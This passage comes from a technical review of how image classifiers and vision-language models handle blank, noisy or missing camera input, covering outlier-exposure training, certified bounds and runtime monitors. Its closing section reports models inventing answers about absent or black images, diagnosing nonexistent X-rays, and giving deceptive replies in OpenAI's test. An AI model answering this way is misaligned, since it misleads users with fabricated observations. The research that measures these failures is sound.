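A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its training error, also called the loss. To make the network unsure about noise, the builder mixes noise images into the training and adds a second term to the usual loss:

total loss = average of −log p(correct label) over the photographs + λ × average of L_noise over the noise images

L_noise is a penalty that is smallest when all labels get the same probability, and λ sets how much it counts. Hein and colleagues use the logarithm of the network's confidence as the penalty. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use the cross-entropy with equal probabilities, which for K labels is

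L_noise = −(log p(1) + … + log p(K)) / K

Here are both penalties for two possible answers to a noise image, with ten labels.

| Prediction | Logarithm of the confidence | Cross-entropy with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 91% for one label, 1% for each of the others | −0.09 | 4.15 |
| 10% for each label | −2.30 | 2.30 |

Equal probabilities reduce the first penalty by 2.21 and the second by 1.85, so either version pushes the network towards them.

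Hendrycks and colleagues mention that when some classes are much more common than others, the target could be the classes' shares of the training set instead of equal probabilities. Using those shares would be a mistake for the two-label inspection camera, because it would teach the network to label static "no defect" with 99% confidence.

Another option is to add a "none of these" label. Bendale and Boult doubted that such a label could cover every unknown object. Hendrycks and colleagues tried it with their outlier images and found that it detected unfamiliar inputs less well than a penalty on the ordinary labels.

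### Accidental noise and worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues call the simplest version confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of the images in each training step are blurred noise, made with the recipe described earlier. The researchers then tested the networks on new noise made the same way.

They also tested worst-case noise. Over 200 steps, a program changed the pixels of a noise image to raise the network's confidence, keeping each value within 0.3 of where it began on a scale of 0 to 1. The result still looks nothing like a training photograph.

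The second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), runs a shorter search of 40 steps during training and applies the penalty to the worst image it finds. The table gives mean confidence on ordinary noise, then on worst-case noise.

| Training images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46.3%, 100% | 10.0%, 10.2% | 10.0%, 16.2% |
| House numbers | 72.0%, 100% | 10.0%, 94.6% | 10.0%, 10.1% |
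| CIFAR-10 | 82.5%, 100% | 10.0%, 98.5% | 10.0%, 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4%, 100% | 1.0%, 98.5% | 1.0%, 1.3% |

On ordinary noise, CEDA and ACET both reach the lowest possible confidence, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred, so the usual threshold rejects all of the noise. Neither method reduces accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, 8.87% of labels were wrong with normal training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. The largest increase in errors was on CIFAR-100, from 31.97% to 32.74% with CEDA.

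CEDA was perfect on ordinary noise but mostly failed on worst-case noise. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) had already searched for images that people cannot recognize but networks label with high confidence. Some of these images look like static.

A network can pass a test on random noise and still give confident labels to some meaningless images. Suppose a tester shows a network 10,000 uniform-noise images of 32 by 32 pixels and gets no confident labels. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all possible images get one. But there are about 10^7398 possible images of this size, and 0.03% of them is still more than 10^7394. Random sampling will practically never hit an image that gets a confident label, while a search that follows the network's response can find one in a few dozen steps.

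The static from a loose cable doesn't depend on how the network responds, so for accidents, I think what matters to a factory is how the network treats the static its own cameras produce. Sabotage is different, because someone who wants bent nuts to pass could search for images that fool the network. Accidents also don't produce a random sample of all possible images. An overexposed camera sends nearly white frames every time, and if the network is confident about those, it will fail every time.

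Hein and colleagues tested something close to this case when they repeated their brightened-noise experiment on the ACET networks. After normal training, nearly all of these images had received more than 95% confidence. After ACET, none did for the digit and CIFAR-100 networks and 3.4% did for the CIFAR-10 network, but 50.2% did for the house-number network. At the median brightness for that network, about 94% of the pixels are pure white. The same network had a mean confidence of 10.0% on the noise from its training recipe, so testing on that noise would not have revealed the problem.

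### Training on unrelated photographs

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the penalty to real photographs of other things instead of to noise. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, they took these photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing those that also appear in the CIFAR sets. For networks with larger inputs, they used photographs from about 22,000 ImageNet categories, leaving out the thousand that are usually used.

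They usually started with a finished classifier and trained it for ten more rounds with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of wrong labels from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the beginning took longer but lowered it to 4.26%. Using only 50,000 outlier photographs worked almost as well as using the full set. Variety matters more than the number of photographs, though only up to a point. A CIFAR-10 network got much better at detection when the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but hardly improved beyond that.

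Someone still has to collect the outliers and remove any that show objects the system is meant to classify. For the inspection camera, a photograph of a nut among the outliers would teach the network to be unsure about nuts.

### Does the training carry over to other noise?

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their networks on three kinds of synthetic images not used in training: Gaussian noise, noise in which every colour value takes one of two extremes, and blobs with sharp edges. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the strange images, which most papers don't do, and measured what share of good images it rejects. The table gives this false-rejection rate before and after outlier exposure.

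| Network trained on | Gaussian noise | Two-valued noise | Blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4% → 0.7% | 47.6% → 0.5% | 16.2% → 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% → 12.1% | 39.0% → 17.1% | 58.0% → 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 72.6% → 45.4% | 51.7% → 49.0% | 79.4% → 0.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 37.1% → 9.4% | 60.4% → 13.5% | 73.7% → 0.1% |

Training on photographs made every network better at detecting synthetic images, but some improved far more than others. The Tiny ImageNet network then detected blobs perfectly, but it would still have to reject half of its good images to catch 95% of the two-valued noise. A builder who tested only blobs would have missed this. The researchers had also used uniform noise, among other altered images, to choose λ, so the noise was not entirely new to the procedure.

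The weakness came partly from the score. Outlier exposure trains the network to make all the probabilities equal, but confidence depends only on the largest. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the cross-entropy with equal probabilities as the score instead, the Tiny ImageNet network ranked Gaussian noise as stranger than a good image 97.1% of the time, up from 76.5%.

Training on noise helped with only some sets of photographs. CEDA cut the share of house numbers that Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network accepted from 78.3% to 14.6%, but the network still accepted about 70% of the pictures in each of three other photographic sets, much as before. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to training photographs and used the results as outliers, but the classifier quickly learned to recognize the added noise and became no better at detecting anything else.

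These findings favour photographs as the main source of outliers, but noise can still be useful in training for a camera that produces it. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that resembled the training classes, detection of the hardest cases improved, but detection of noise became slightly worse. A builder who wants to detect camera failures could train on a mix of photographs and recordings of the camera's own faults, and hold back some kinds of fault for testing. Neither set of experiments included black frames among its synthetic images. These are easy to add to the training, but near-black frames with some grain should be included too.

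Some changes to training lower a network's confidence on noise without using any outliers. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports this for mixup, which blends random pairs of training images and their labels.

### Guarantees around each image

A search for worst-case noise can miss images that make the network overconfident. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead calculate an upper limit on the network's confidence that holds for every image whose colour values are all within a small distance ε of a given image's.

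The calculation, called interval bound propagation, finds the lowest and highest possible values of each unit, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2a − 3b + 0.5, where the pixel values a and b are 0.5 and 0.4 and ε is 0.01. The unit's output is 0.30 for the original image. Its lowest possible output is 0.25, when a is 0.49 and b is 0.41, and its highest is 0.35, when a is 0.51 and b is 0.39. The ranges for the first layer are then used to calculate the ranges for the second, and so on up to the logits. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1 / (1 + 9e^(−1)), or 23%.

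Their training method, GOOD, penalizes these upper limits. The outliers used in training were all photographs, so the networks had never seen the uniform noise in the test. The next table is for networks trained on house numbers, with ε at 0.03. Its last three columns show how often a network was more confident about a random house number than about a random noise image. The first of these is for the unaltered noise, the second is for the worst version that a search found, and the third is the share that the calculation guarantees.

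| Training | Accuracy | Ordinary noise | Worst found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.5% | 99.4% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| ACET, with photographs | 96.0% | 99.9% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| GOOD | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A guarantee of 0.0% means the calculation proved nothing about the network, which may still do well. GOOD adds nothing for accidental noise here, because even normal training reached 99.4%.

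On CIFAR-10, applying the strict penalty to all outliers made the network worse at telling its own classes from the similar photographs in CIFAR-100. Given one image from each dataset, it was more confident about the CIFAR-10 image 70.0% of the time, compared with 84.3% after normal training. The outliers still included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, which probably made the network unsure about good images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced this effect by applying the strict penalty only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each training step.

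They report almost no loss of accuracy, since this version labelled 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as a normally trained network of the same design. However, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) argue in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that GOOD works only with shallow networks, because the ranges widen from layer to layer, and that it does not scale to ImageNet. These shallow networks are much less accurate than the best classifiers, and the network that Hendrycks and colleagues used got about 95% right on the same CIFAR-10 images.

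Meinke and colleagues' own method, ProoD, moves the guarantee into a second, smaller task. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q that an image is in-distribution. The system then combines it with the classifier's probability for each label:

final probability = q × classifier's probability + (1 − q) / K

If interval bounds show that q is at most 5% throughout the neighbourhood of a noise image, the final confidence with ten classes can't exceed 0.05 + 0.95 / 10, or 14.5%, whatever the classifier does. The classifier can therefore have any design, and Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary detection. They also constrain the discriminator's last layer so that the final confidence can't keep growing far from the training data, as the ReLU theorem predicts it will in ordinary networks. The discriminator tends to give low values of q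 to good images too, which lowers their confidence. The researchers correct for this by shifting its output upwards, which weakens the guarantee somewhat.

These guarantees are more useful for black frames than for static. With ε at 0.01, a guarantee for a pure black image covers every frame in which no value exceeds 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With ε at 0.03, the limit is 7. If the noise from a camera with its lens cap on stays within that limit, one calculation replaces thousands of test images. Two images of static differ by far more than ε at most pixels, so a guarantee for one doesn't cover the other.

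### Noise before the real training

More recently, Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, trained networks on Gaussian noise with randomly chosen labels before showing them any photographs. Since the labels have nothing to do with the noise, the best a network can do is learn to give each of the ten labels a probability of 10%, whatever the input.

The networks then trained on CIFAR-10 photographs as usual. Compared with networks that had not trained on noise first, they were more accurate, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and they were less confident about images of house numbers, which they had never seen. The researchers did not test the finished networks on noise. Training on photographs could have undone what the networks learned about noise, whereas CEDA keeps applying its penalty until training ends.

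Cheon and Paik's *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. The experiments in the 2024 version used plain networks of two to six layers and at most 32,000 photographs. Cheon and Paik expect the effect to hold in larger models but say they had not tested it in real applications or on standard benchmarks. The results for the other methods in this section also come from networks of 2022 or earlier, most of them small, so anyone using a current vision transformer would have to measure the effect again. Outlier exposure is the easiest method to try because it needs only a short extra round of training on a finished classifier.

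## Can the fault be caught outside the model?

Ordinary code can detect many camera faults, such as an unplugged camera, before the network runs. This takes almost no computation and doesn't require retraining the network. But each check covers only part of the path from the lens to the model, so it's important to know which faults it misses.

### Checks on the link

The earliest check is a checksum, a number that the camera computes from all the bits of a frame and sends along with it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the two numbers differ, something changed in transit. MIPI, an industry alliance that sets standards for connecting camera chips to processors, describes a version for car cameras in *CSE adds functional safety to automotive image sensor data streams*. This checksum has 32 bits, so a randomly scrambled frame has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing.

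A checksum can detect only changes that occur between the camera's calculation and the receiver's. If a glove covers the lens, the camera computes a correct checksum for a black picture and the receiver accepts it. The checksum also can't detect damage done by a decoder or resizing program after the receiver's check.

MIPI adds a frame counter. If the receiver gets frames 41, 42 and 44, it has lost frame 43, and if it gets 42 twice, the link has repeated a frame. This catches some frozen frames. But if the camera's image processor is stuck and outputs the same picture every time, the camera may give each copy a new number, so the counter won't reveal the fault.

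A frame counter can't reveal a fault when no frames arrive, so the receiver also needs a time-out. A camera that sends 25 frames a second should deliver one every 40 milliseconds, so the receiver might raise an alarm after 120 milliseconds without a frame. That catches a pulled plug, provided the program doesn't repeat the last good frame and count it as new.

Frames can also arrive in order and at the expected rate but be ten minutes old because they have been waiting in a queue. Only a timestamp reveals this. The camera has to add it when it takes the picture, since a timestamp added on arrival makes an old picture look new. The camera's clock also has to agree with the receiving computer's.

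Carmakers use much the same checks for messages between a car's computers. The *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, covers a counter, a checksum, the message length, a time-out and a data identifier. The identifier helps detect when the left camera's picture arrives in place of the right camera's.

MIPI offers its checks to designers who need to meet levels B to D of ISO 26262, the car safety standard, where D is the strictest. The checks apply to the transmission, so a link that meets level D can still accurately deliver a black picture.

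A new car's cable should rarely be at fault. In slides on MIPI's standards, Thanigasalam (2025) put the error rate of MIPI's long-distance link at one error over the vehicle's lifespan. This is a specification, not a measurement from cars in use, and it is unlikely to account for plugs shaken loose by vibration.

### Checks on the picture

Two pictures from a working camera are almost never identical in every bit, even if nothing moves, because the sensor's readings fluctuate. A program can compare each frame with the one before and raise an alarm after, say, five identical frames. This catches the stuck image processor. If the comparison runs just before the frames enter the model, it also catches software that repeats the last good frame.

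It misses a loop of several old frames and an old frame on which the software prints a running clock. It can also raise false alarms on compressed video, because the encoder may record "no change" for an entire motionless picture.

Brightness and variance limits can be applied to a single frame. The program computes the frame's average pixel value and its standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary, and rejects the frame if either is outside the range of good pictures. A capped camera might send a frame with an average of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale and a standard deviation of 1. The program would easily reject that frame despite its grain.

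Static is harder to catch. Full-range uniform noise has an average pixel value of 127.5 and a standard deviation of about 74, and a high-contrast photograph can have the same values. Shuffling a photograph's pixels changes neither number, so the program has to compare neighbouring pixels instead. In full-range noise, neighbouring pixels differ by 85 on average, far more than in a photograph of smooth metal.

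Where the check runs also matters. After the 9-by-9 averaging described earlier, the static's standard deviation is only about 8, so a lower limit on variance will catch it.

All these limits depend on the scene. A working camera in an unlit hall at night will fall below any sensible brightness limit.

### Checks against another sensor

Suppose the factory puts a light barrier across the belt to count each passing nut. If the barrier counts a nut and the camera's picture hasn't changed, the picture is probably frozen. If the picture is black, the lens is probably covered. A second camera can do the same job, and comparing the two pictures might also reveal blur in one of them.

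This kind of check misses faults that affect both sensors, such as a power cut or a failed decoder that both cameras share. It is also much better at showing that a camera is dead than that a label is wrong, since the light barrier can't tell a bent nut from a sound one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that redundant sensing is difficult for complex vision tasks because there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

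The table follows from how the checks work and doesn't report measurements.

| Fault | Link checks | Picture checks | Another sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Miss it | Brightness limit catches it | Catches it |
| Bits damaged in the cable | Checksum catches them | Catch heavy damage only | May catch heavy damage |
| Pulled plug | Time-out catches it | Catch a black or repeated substitute | Catches it |
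| Camera keeps sending one old picture | Miss it if each copy gets a new number and time | Comparison catches it | Catches it once the scene changes |
| Wrong byte order after the link | Miss it | Neighbour differences usually catch it | A second camera may catch it |
| Rounding error just before the model | Miss it | Catch it only on the model's exact input | Misses it unless someone compares labels |

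### Watching the confidences of many pictures

Sun and Lampert's test, KS(conf), checks the confidences that the model outputs. It needs no access to the inside of the network, so it also works with a bought-in classifier that the user can't inspect.

The procedure has four steps:

1. After installation, while an expert makes sure that everything is normal, run the classifier on a set of good pictures and store the confidences in order.
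2. During operation, collect the confidences of the next m pictures. Replace each one with its rank, the share of stored confidences that are lower. A rank of 0.3 means that 30% of the good pictures got a lower confidence.
3. Sort the ranks from r_1 to r_m and compute how far they are from an even spread between 0 and 1. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which depends only on m and the acceptable rate of false alarms, α.

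distance = max over k of max(r_k − (k − 1)/m, k/m − r_k)

threshold ≈ √(−0.5 × log(α/2) / m)

Sun and Lampert give exact thresholds for small batches. With α at 1%, the threshold is 0.67 for five pictures, 0.49 for ten, 0.16 for a hundred and 0.05 for a thousand. Here are three invented batches of five.

| Batch | Ranks | Distance | Alarm at 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good photographs | 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.15 | No |
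| Static with low confidence | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Identical black frames | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | No |

The black frames get an ordinary confidence, so a threshold on single pictures would never reject them. KS(conf) catches them once the batch reaches ten pictures. If every rank equals r, the distance is the larger of r and 1 − r, which is at least 0.5 and so exceeds the ten-picture threshold of 0.49. The same argument applies to frozen frames. In experiments with repeated images, Sun and Lampert found that KS(conf) detected them reliably in batches of 30 or more, while tests based on average confidence needed far larger batches or failed.

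They also damaged 100,000 ImageNet test photographs in several ways and ran five networks on them. The next table gives the smallest batch size at which KS(conf) flagged all 10,000 damaged batches, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Noise strength is the standard deviation on the 0-to-255 scale. A "dead" pixel is pure black or pure white.

| Damage | Easiest network | Hardest network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 5 | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
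| Noise, strength 20 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Noise, strength 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Dead pixels, 1% | 300 | 5,000 |
| Dead pixels, 10% | 100 | 300 |
| Dead pixels, 80% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Dead pixels, 100% | 10 | 50 |
| Lost focus, blur strength 1 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Lost focus, blur strength 5 | 10 | 30 |

KS(conf) needed at most 50 images to detect pure static, in which every pixel is dead. Detection was hardest with NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five networks, which labelled all of the static "window screen" with higher average confidence than it gave good photographs. KS(conf) still detected the fault because the confidences were distributed differently. For photographs dimmed to a hundredth of their brightness, which makes them practically black, it needed batches of five to ten.

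More damage isn't always easier to detect. Thirty pictures were enough to detect the fault from NASNetAlarge's confidences when 60% of pixels were dead, but it took 1,000 at 80%, because the confidences happened to resemble those for good photographs. All five networks date from 2018 or earlier, and they reacted so differently that the batch sizes can't be carried over to a current model.

### What waiting for a batch costs

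If the inspection camera takes its 10,000 pictures a day at an even pace, a batch of ten takes about a minute and a half, a hundred take 14 minutes, and a thousand take 2.4 hours. Nuts keep passing the camera while a batch fills. Sun and Lampert deliberately designed the test to alert a person without withholding labels or otherwise interfering with the classifier.

In return, false alarms become rare. With batches of a hundred and α at 1%, the factory gets about one a day, compared with 500 false rejections from a single-image detector at the usual setting. Raising the threshold from 0.16 to 0.22 reduces false alarms to one every hundred days.

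KS(conf) can hardly detect short faults. Two ruined frames in a batch of a hundred can change the distance by at most 0.02, far too little to reach the threshold. It would miss the 20 static images a day from a bad connection at any batch size if they were spread over the day.

The thresholds also depend on the pictures in a batch being independent. That may be roughly true on a belt where each picture shows a new nut. But when a working camera films an empty corridor, the model's confidence is almost the same in every frame, and KS(conf) would treat the camera as frozen. Sun and Lampert acknowledge that video needs a different calibration.

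### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared checks run before the model with checks run after it on one task, which was to find the runway in pictures taken from an approaching aircraft. They trained a small version of YOLOv5, an object detector, to draw a box around the runway, using synthetic pictures of 22 runways. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 others. They counted the detector as wrong on a picture if it missed the runway or drew a false or badly placed box.

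They built three runtime monitors, which check a system while it operates:

- The conditions monitor (in their terms, for the operational design domain) ignores the picture. It checks whether the aircraft's position and angles fit a normal landing approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway.
- The image monitor (out-of-distribution) measures brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which is low for an even picture and high for a varied one. It rejects a picture if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures.
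- The model monitor (out-of-model-scope) looks at the detector's internal values for each box it draws, and compares them with the values from correct detections in training.

Most scores that other papers call OOD detectors, including confidence and Mahalanobis distance, would count as model monitors here because they depend on how the network processed the image.

On ordinary test pictures, the detector was wrong 20.2% of the time. The percentages below follow from the published rates.

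| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The image monitor did barely better here than rejecting a fifth of the pictures at random. That isn't surprising, since most of the errors were unrelated to brightness or edges. The model monitor was more selective.

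The researchers then degraded the pictures with extra brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise, each at three strengths. They left the position data unchanged, so the conditions monitor could not detect the changes and they tested only the other two monitors. The conditions monitor would also miss a real camera fault, because a camera can fail while the aircraft is exactly where it should be.

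These are the results at the strongest setting.

| Degradation | Detector wrong | Wrong results the image monitor rejected | Wrong results the model monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 100% | 34% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 21% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 96% | 27% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 70% | 20% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% | 6% |

Four simple measurements beat the model monitor on every type of degradation. On the noisiest pictures, the model monitor rejected 46% of the correct results and only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because it can only examine boxes that the detector has drawn, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether. A black frame would probably get past this monitor for the same reason, though the researchers didn't test one.

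The image monitor succeeded, but it also rejected many pictures that the detector could handle. At the mildest noise setting, the detector was still right on 68% of the pictures, but the monitor rejected 99.8% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such degradations are rare. Rejecting nearly every picture would be right if the images were meaningless, but with a slightly noisy camera on final approach, it means losing a system that mostly works.

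### Is a detector inside the model still necessary?

There is good evidence that simple checks can catch flat and frozen frames without a neural network. A brightness limit rejects every black frame, while Mahalanobis accepted them on six of the nine ImageNet networks described earlier. A frame counter or a comparison between frames can catch a frozen picture that no single-image detector could distinguish from a normal one. Engineers can also verify a fixed rule, and a time-out directs the repair crew to the cable, whereas a low detector score has many possible causes.

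The opposing argument is that somebody has to think of each fault before writing a rule for it, and that a picture can go wrong after the last check. For example, the rounding error that turns a good picture black just before it reaches the model gets past every link check and every check on the operator's screen. Running the picture checks on the exact numbers that the model receives would catch this error, so the example is mostly an argument about where to put the checks.

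The stronger objection to checking outside the model is that the checks can miss faults nobody listed in advance. For example, the detector misjudged 38.6% of pictures with frosted blur at the middle setting, and the image monitor rejected only 15% of those errors because the pictures looked normal in all four measurements. The model monitor alone rejected about as many, 16%, but the two together rejected 29%, so they were catching largely different errors. The test used corrupted pictures rather than meaningless ones, so it doesn't show that a model monitor would help with meaningless images that pass the simple checks.

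Dario and colleagues note that a model can fail because of faults that don't appear in its input. If the computer's memory is damaged, for instance, the model can give a good picture a nonsensical label even though the picture passed every input check. Only a method that monitors the model's internal values or outputs, such as KS(conf), might detect such a fault.

Nobody in this dispute can cite a figure for how often real faults get past the simple checks. A factory should start with those checks, because they catch the most common forms of a dead camera without any training. A model-level detector is worth adding if it catches recorded faults that the simple checks miss and the factory can tolerate its false alarms. The landing study found too many false alarms, and concluded that even its individual monitors left the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

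## What do vision-language models say about a blank, noisy or missing image?

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Unlike a classifier, which has to pick a label, it can reply "the image is black". That is the right reply if a factory camera sends a black frame and the question is which side of the nut is scratched. But the model can also reply "the left side", because the question implies that there is a scratched nut, and a language model can continue from there without any picture. It may add a fluent description of the scratch, which can make the reply look more trustworthy than a bare label.

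### Black images

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, put 1,000 questions from public test sets to nine open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can inspect. Typical questions asked how many objects a photograph showed, or whether it showed a particular one. Each model answered with the original photograph and again with a black image of the same size, giving 9,000 pairs of model and question. The researchers sorted the pairs with three tests:

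1. Registration. Does the black image make sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable? For each sentence, subtract its average log-probability per token with the photograph from the same figure with the black image, and take the largest gain. A gain above 1.5 passes, which means the sentence's tokens became about 4.5 times as probable.
2. Dependence. Do the probabilities of the answer's tokens change? The measure is KL divergence, averaged over the 30% of tokens that change most, and a value above 1.0 passes.
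3. Reply. Does the model refuse, or does it give an answer as if it could see something? Another language model judged this, and was right in about 95% of 200 replies that the researchers checked.

A model might give "bent" 90% and "sound" 10% for a photograph of a bent nut. If replacing the photograph with a black frame changes these figures to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23 and the pair fails the dependence test. If the black frame reverses the original figures, the divergence is 1.76 and the pair passes, but the model now answers "sound" even though the frame shows no nut.

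| Category | Blank registers | Answer depends on image | Reply to black image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Invented answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refusal | 47.8% |

"Visual sycophancy" is a slightly misleading name, since no user was pressuring the model. Hong and Quan separate the categories because they may need different repairs. Perceptual blindness may need a better image encoder, shortcuts may need a stronger link between image and text, and sycophancy may need a change in how the model is trained to reply.

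The 28.1% also depends on the thresholds chosen. Raising the dependence threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the figure from 35.8% to 14.7%. The share of invented answers needs no threshold and is probably more useful for choosing a model. It averages 47% for black images. The next table gives this share for each model, along with the results for Gaussian noise. The last column shows how often the model claimed to see the objects in the question when the photograph contained none of them.

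| Model | Black | Noise | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% | 37.1% |

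The two Qwen3-VL models gave robust refusals in 93% and 98% of pairs. Pixtral-12B gave them in 8% and showed visual sycophancy in 72%. Its average registration gain was 3.12, twice the threshold, so the black image did make an admission more probable, but the model still said that the image was blank in only 2 of 1,000 replies.

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often, but their results support this more clearly for Llama-3.2 than for Qwen2.5-VL. In Llama-3.2, the rate on black images rose from 45.8% in the 11B version to 76.4% in the 90B version. In Qwen2.5-VL, visual sycophancy rose with size, but the total share of invented answers fell slightly because shortcuts became much rarer. The newer Qwen3-VL generation made a far bigger difference than size did. Hong and Quan suspect its later training is the reason, but can't separate that from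 other changes.

Someone reading the replies will often miss that the image was blank. Two people examined 25 visual sycophancy replies and found that 20 gave a direct answer with no hint of a problem. Yet in all nine models, a simple linear classifier could use the model's internal values to tell black images from photographs with at least 99% accuracy. The information was available inside the model, though the model may not have used it when forming the reply.

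### When no image arrives

When an image upload fails, the model may receive only the question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Mirage*. They gave the name "mirage" to replies that describe an image the model never received and express no doubt about it. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, where a model might add false details to a real image.

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" Researchers sent the questions to models without images and had GPT-5 judge the replies. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. On average, they produced mirages, answers that treat a missing image as if it were present, more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 reported that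 a chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality.

An instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Developers use such instructions to keep a model's answers close to the picture, but they evidently have the opposite effect when there is no picture.

The models reported that the image was missing more often in the companies' own chat programs than through an API, the interface for other software. This advantage disappeared when the prompt contained a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". A factory's program could easily send that line by mistake, for instance by writing it before checking whether the upload worked.

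With a line like this in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed nonexistent medical images of five types, 200 times each. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than normal findings. A classifier trained mostly on undamaged nuts may instead default to "no defect", but a builder can't assume that a missing image will produce a harmless answer.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal any of this. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Luck explains only part of that. On five-option microscopy questions, where random choice would give 20%, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 61.5% with them.

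OpenAI published its own test with missing images when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted deceptive replies, those that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate was 87% for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks that lacked something essential, including questions about absent images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

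The questions, prompts and definitions of failure all differ from those in Phantom-0, which may explain why the 9% seems hard to reconcile with the Phantom-0 results. OpenAI's test also closely resembles the training it used. The result is good evidence that training can remove most of the fault in one setting, but weaker evidence of how a model will answer a short question about an X-ray.

### Black, noisy and absent images are separate tests

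Qwen2.5-VL-72B invented answers for 40% of black images but only 9% of noisy ones, while the 7B version did worse on noise than on black. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap when its questions included an "unknown" option. The table shows how often three models chose that option.

| Model | No image | 75% of the area black | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
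| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| InternVL3-8B | 11% | 0% | 1% |

The black and noisy images here are corrupted rather than meaningless, because part of the photograph remains and a model may be right to answer from it. With no image to answer from, all the models Lan and colleagues tested dropped to roughly chance accuracy. Even then, Qwen3-VL-32B never chose the listed option "unknown", although it refused nearly every fully black image in Hong and Quan's experiment.

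### Can mirages happen with a good image?

A model could also ignore a good photograph and answer from the question alone. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when they removed the image, and genuine if the model then said that it needed the image. They rephrased each question four times to look for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels.

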